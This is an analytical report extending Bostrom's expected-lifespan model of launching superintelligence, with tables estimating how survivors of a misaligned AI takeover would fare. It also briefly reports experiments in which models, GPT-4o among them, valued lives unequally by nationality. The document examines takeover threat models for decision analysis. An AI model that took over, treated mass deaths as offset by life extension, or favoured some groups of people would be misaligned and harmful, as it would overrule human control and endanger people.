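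Human writing may also help survivors because it is mostly about particular people, with names, illnesses and families, whereas deer usually appear in park records as a number per square kilometre. If an AI's idea of humans came from those texts, it might think of humans more as an owner thinks of a dog than as a manager thinks of a herd. This is a guess about how training shapes concern. The experiments on how models value lives give it mixed support, because the models in them traded groups of people against one another by nationality.

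## How long would survivors live with its help and without it?

An AI that spared people and then ignored them would leave them to die of natural causes. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, but that figure depends on drug factories, power stations and clean water. If a takeover wrecked these, more people would die from infected cuts, contaminated wells and difficult births, and survivors would have much less time left.

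### Lifespans without modern medicine

Hunter-gatherers have an average life expectancy at birth of about 30 years, according to *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*. Among the Hadza of Tanzania it is 35.5 years for women and 30.8 for men. Among the Raute, who hunt and gather in Nepal, it is 27.6 years for women and 21.1 for men, according to *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal*. *Human uniqueness* finds that life expectancy is only marginally higher in small-scale societies that don't live by hunting and gathering.

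Towns and governments didn't guarantee long lives either. Roman Egypt had scribes, weavers and soldiers, and its officials took censuses. The surviving returns, from AD 12 to 259, are probably the best population record from the ancient world, according to *Youth in the study of comparative physiology*. Half the girls died in childhood, and women's life expectancy at birth was probably in the low twenties.

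These averages are low mainly because so many children died. A hunter-gatherer's yearly risk of death falls steeply from infancy, stays about level until age 40 and then climbs. Figures in *Perspectives of Homo sapiens lifespan extension* imply that about 40% of people in such conditions reach 45 and that those who do live about 21 more years on average. In groups with little outside contact, adults most commonly die between 68 and 78, according to *Productivity loss associated with functional disability in a contemporary small-scale subsistence population*.

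Most people alive today are already past the dangerous first years of life, so they would lose less than the fall in life expectancy at birth suggests. A rough estimate made for this report applies hunter-gatherer death rates to the world's current mix of ages. A ten-year-old would have about 40 years left, a 45-year-old 21 and a 70-year-old perhaps 8. The average would be about 28 years, about 30% below today's 40, whereas life expectancy at birth would fall by more than half.

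Survivors might do better than this, because they would know about germs and could boil water and wash their hands without a pharmaceutical industry. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* notes that recorded life expectancy rose by about three months a year for 160 years, and attributes much of the rise to sanitation, nutrition and public health.

Without the AI's help, survivors might also do much worse than hunter-gatherers. Patients on dialysis would die within weeks of losing it. Hunter-gatherers know how to feed themselves from the land, while roughly half of humanity eats food grown with factory-made nitrogen fertiliser. If fertiliser and fuel stopped arriving, billions of people could starve within a year or two. An estimate of deaths from the takeover might already include that famine, so adding the famine deaths to it could count them twice.

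### Russia in the 1990s

Lives can also get shorter while infrastructure keeps working. When the Soviet Union broke up, many Russians lost their jobs, their savings and much of the state they relied on, but most power stations and hospitals kept running and there was no famine. Yet between 1990 and 1994, life expectancy at birth fell from about 64 to 58 for men and from 74 to 71 for women, and it took around twenty years to recover.

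Most of the extra deaths were among working-age adults, and the main causes were heart disease, accidents, violence and heavy drinking. The collapse explains only part of the rise, because an anti-alcohol campaign in the late 1980s had postponed some of the deaths. But medical care did get worse. Vaccination faltered, and diphtheria returned across the former Soviet Union, with more than 150,000 cases and about 5,000 deaths during the 1990s.

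Survivors of a takeover could suffer similar losses even if the AI left every clinic open. Many would be grieving, and their work and savings might be worthless. Russians could import grain and drugs from countries that hadn't collapsed, which survivors of a global takeover couldn't do.

So survivors without help might live about 40 more years if everything kept working, a few years less if society broke down as Russia's did, and about 28 if they had food but no modern medicine. They could live more than 40 if the AI let them run their own laboratories and they made good progress.

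### Bostrom's 40 years and 1,400 years

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. For a world without superintelligence, he subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result to 40 years. That is probably a few years too low, because people who have already reached 60 can expect to live well past 73. In a world with superintelligence, people live for another 1,400 years on average, unless the launch kills everyone at once. If the chance of that is x, launching gives people longer lives on average when

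(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

He then assumes that life after superintelligence is better as well as longer. If each year is twice as good as a year now, the limit on acceptable risk rises to 98.6%, and if it is ten times as good, to 99.7%. He also considers a gain of only 20 years, which might happen if ageing remained untreated. The limit drops to 33.3%, or 66.7% if life is twice as good. Almost all of the tolerance for risk in the first version comes from the centuries of extra life.

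These limits apply to the risk of extinction. A misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so Bostrom says the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher, "plausibly as high as 100%". On this view, launching could lengthen people's lives on average even if the AI were certain to be misaligned. In footnotes, he suggests that x could stand for the expected share of people who die, and cites writers, including Christiano and Greenblatt, who doubt that everyone would die.

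Using x this way gives every survivor 1,400 years. With Greenblatt's estimate that about half of people would die, the average is 0.5 × 1,400, or 700 years. With Levin's figure of 89%, it is 154 years. Both averages are far more than 40 years. But Greenblatt's estimate doesn't cover how survivors would be treated. If half of people died and the rest lived only as long as people do now, the average would be 20 years.

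If it gave survivors no help, an AI that was certain to be misaligned would shorten lives on average unless it killed nobody. The claim about 100% is correct only if enough survivors get much longer lives.

Bostrom's paper also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including simulations, aliens and trade between superintelligences. But it cites Greenblatt, whose case for people being spared rests largely on compensation from such outsiders. Someone who excludes them should probably expect more deaths and less medicine than Greenblatt does.

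### Adding survivors to the model

The following extension of Bostrom's model is original. It uses four quantities:

- m is the chance that the AI is misaligned and takes over.
- f is the share of people who die in the takeover.
- g is the chance that a survivor receives radical life extension.
- S is the average number of years left to a survivor who doesn't receive it.

Launching gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

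(1 − m) · 1,400 + m(1 − f)[g · 1,400 + (1 − g)S] > 40

The first part covers an AI that works as intended and treats everyone, and the second covers the survivors of a takeover. If misalignment is certain, m is 1 and the first part disappears. The table shows how large g must then be, for survivors who would otherwise live as long as people do now and for those who would otherwise have no modern medicine.

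| Share of people who die | Chance of life extension needed if S is 40 years | Chance needed if S is 28 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3% | 4% |
| 75% | 9% | 10% |
| 89% | 24% | 24% |
| 97% | 95% | 95% |

Losing modern medicine would be terrible for survivors, but it barely affects the result when many people die, because the difference between 28 and 40 years is small beside a life of 1,400 years. The number of deaths matters far more. A small chance of treatment is enough if Greenblatt is right about deaths, but it has to be eight times as large if Levin's figure of 89% is right.

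Suppose the 3% figure means that the AI treats 3% of survivors and ignores the rest. Out of every 100 people alive today, 50 die in the takeover, 48 or 49 live for another 40 years, and one or two live for 1,400. The average is about 40 years, the same as if nobody had built the AI. The formula gives the same average if g is instead a 3% chance that the AI treats all survivors, though most people would see the two gambles as very different.

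A delay before treatment would raise the requirement slightly. If survivors had to wait ten years, with a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, about 22% would die before the treatment arrived. If the takeover had killed half of all people, this delay would raise the level that g must exceed from 3% to about 4%.

More modest help changes the result. Suppose the AI cures cancer and heart disease but leaves ageing alone, so that survivors live for another 60 years. If half of people die, the average is at most 30 years, which is too low to justify launching even if survivors were certain to get this help (g = 1). Launching could raise the average years people have left only if fewer than a third of them died. If a quarter died, survivors would need about a 67% chance of getting this help.

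If half of people died and the survivors were certain to get help, they would each have to live more than 80 more years for launching a misaligned AI to lengthen lives on average. If they had only a 10% chance of getting help, that help would have to let them live more than 440 more years. The AI would therefore have to treat ageing, or come close to it. Cures for today's diseases wouldn't make up for the deaths.

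In all these calculations, misalignment is certain. If its chance were 50%, the prospect of an aligned AI would by itself contribute 700 years to average remaining life, and launching would be the better choice even if every survivor of a takeover died the next day. In the basic model, the treatment of survivors can change the decision only when the chance of misalignment is above 97%, but it affects how long people live at lower chances too. At 50%, with half of people dying in a takeover, average remaining life would be 710 years if survivors got no help and 1,050 if they all did.

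### When later years count for less

Few people value the year 3200 as much as next year. Bostrom allows for this in later versions of his model by applying his medium discount rate of 3% a year. In the formula for expected years of life, that amounts to adding 3% to the yearly risk of death. A life of 40 years then counts as

1 ÷ (1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 18.2 years

and a life of 1,400 years counts as about 32.6. The longer life is now worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much.

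If a takeover is certain and kills half of people, the survivors' long lives are worth at most 16.3 years per person alive today. That is less than 18.2 years, so no chance of treatment is high enough. But if aided life is also twice as good as life today, the chance of treatment, g, only has to exceed about 39%.

With discounting, the treatment of survivors also matters at much lower risks of misalignment. The next table gives the highest chance of misalignment at which launching still beats never launching. The calculations are original and assume that survivors without help live for another 40 years. In the last row, life is twice as good for anyone who gets 1,400 years.

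| How people value the future | Everyone dies | Half die, no help | Half die, all survivors treated | 89% die, no help | 89% die, all survivors treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 97% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 3% a year | 44% | 61% | 88% | 47% | 50% |
| 3% a year, and aided life is twice as good | 72% | 84% | 100% | 74% | 81% |

At a 3% discount rate, how the AI treats survivors could decide the question for someone who puts the chance of misalignment between 61% and 88% and expects half of people to die. It makes very little difference to someone who expects 89% to die, because few people would be left to benefit.

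People may also feel that each extra year adds less to a long life than to a short one. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. In his medium case, the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Applying this to these lifespans without a yearly discount makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40. If misalignment were certain, survivors would then need about an 8% chance of treatment if half of people died, and about 63% if 89% died.

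The balance also depends on age. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. At a 3% discount rate, a misaligned AI that killed half of people could still be a good bet for a 70-year-old with about 15 years left, if she had more than a 47% chance of treatment after surviving. For a ten-year-old with about 65 years left, even certain treatment would not make it a good bet. But the 70-year-old would be less likely to live until the treatment was ready, especially if the takeover had closed the hospitals.

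### Waiting instead of never launching

A superintelligence could be launched later rather than now or never, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year. In his basic timing model, where a disaster kills everyone and later years of life count as much as earlier ones, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years. Beyond that, deaths from ordinary causes during the delay would outweigh the added safety.

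In this calculation, the best wait also depends on how much the AI would help survivors. Suppose a misaligned AI would kill half of all people. If it gave survivors no help, the best wait would be 9.2 years, almost the same as if it killed everyone. The best wait would fall to 6.5 years if each survivor had an even chance of life extension, and to 2.8 years if all of them were sure to get it.

A mistake about how the AI would treat survivors could therefore be dangerous. Developers who were sure that it would give survivors medical care would launch after 2.8 years, when the chance of misalignment was still 37%. If they assumed it would give no help, they would wait until that chance had fallen to 19%. Nobody knows much about a misaligned AI's motives, so expecting it to help survivors is a poor reason to accept almost twice the risk of a takeover.

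Waiting could also give other medical research time to succeed. One commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that Bostrom treats such progress as a side case and never estimates its likelihood, although he admits it could change the best launch date considerably. Another called the choice between superintelligence and no great advances a false dichotomy, because narrower AI could also provide ambitious benefits.

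Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving brains after death, would be a good reason to wait longer. He added that longevity medicine had progressed slowly so far, that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world, and that very few people sign up for brain preservation. He also thought AI short of full superintelligence might speed up the medicine, which he gave as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible. In the paper he imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people could expect to live that long.

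Better ordinary medicine would also make a misaligned AI a worse bet. Suppose people could expect 100 more years without superintelligence, but a takeover would kill half of them and cut survivors who got no help back to 40. Survivors would then need about a 12% chance of life extension to make up for the loss. They would need 26% if people could expect 200 years without superintelligence, and at 700 years or more even certain life extension would not be enough.

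### How much depends on the number 1,400?

A critic in the same discussion argued that Bostrom could just as easily have chosen a million or a billion years, which would have favoured an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom replied that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI is quite risky. He had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. He also said that his fuller models, which include discounting and diminishing returns, don't always favour launching immediately, even if people would live for a billion years.

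The calculations for survivors support his view. At a 3% discount, a billion years of life counts as about 33.3 years, barely more than the 32.6 for a life of 1,400 years. Launching would still be worse than not launching if a takeover were certain and killed half of people. Without discounting, even a tiny chance of living a billion years would outweigh almost any number of deaths. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to distrust the 3% threshold too, because both come from the same kind of multiplication.

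### What an average leaves out

Averages can also hide who gets the extra years. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, a scenario one commenter raised, average remaining life would rise by about four and a half hours. Wealth might not matter after a takeover, but an AI could still favour some survivors over others, as GPT-4o favoured some nationalities in experiments.

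Another commenter objected to the footnote about the share of people who die. In the basic model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the second outcome horrifying. Bostrom replied that he meant only to show that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk was acceptable. He also thought there might be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance. The objection still applies to the break-even figures for survivors, because they are all calculated as if an extra century for one person made up for the early deaths of several others.

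The most common complaint was that the model ignores people who haven't been born. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this view correct, all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a better one. A commenter tried a compromise in which people give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that fell by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect about 1,008 years of life. Someone who cares about later generations also has a reason to prefer a misaligned AI that spares people to one that kills them all, even if it never gives them medicine, because survivors could have children.

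Other commenters objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome. Bostrom's formula allows only positive values for the quality of life, so it can't represent a long life in misery.

Suppose that b is the chance that a survivor lives for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as a good long life is good. If misalignment is certain, half of people die and later years count in full, launching beats never launching only when

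g > 0.03 + 1.06b

Each percentage point of risk of a long and terrible life (b) therefore raises the required chance of a long and good one (g) by slightly more than one percentage point. If b were 5%, g would have to exceed about 8%. If b were as large as g, no value of g would be enough.
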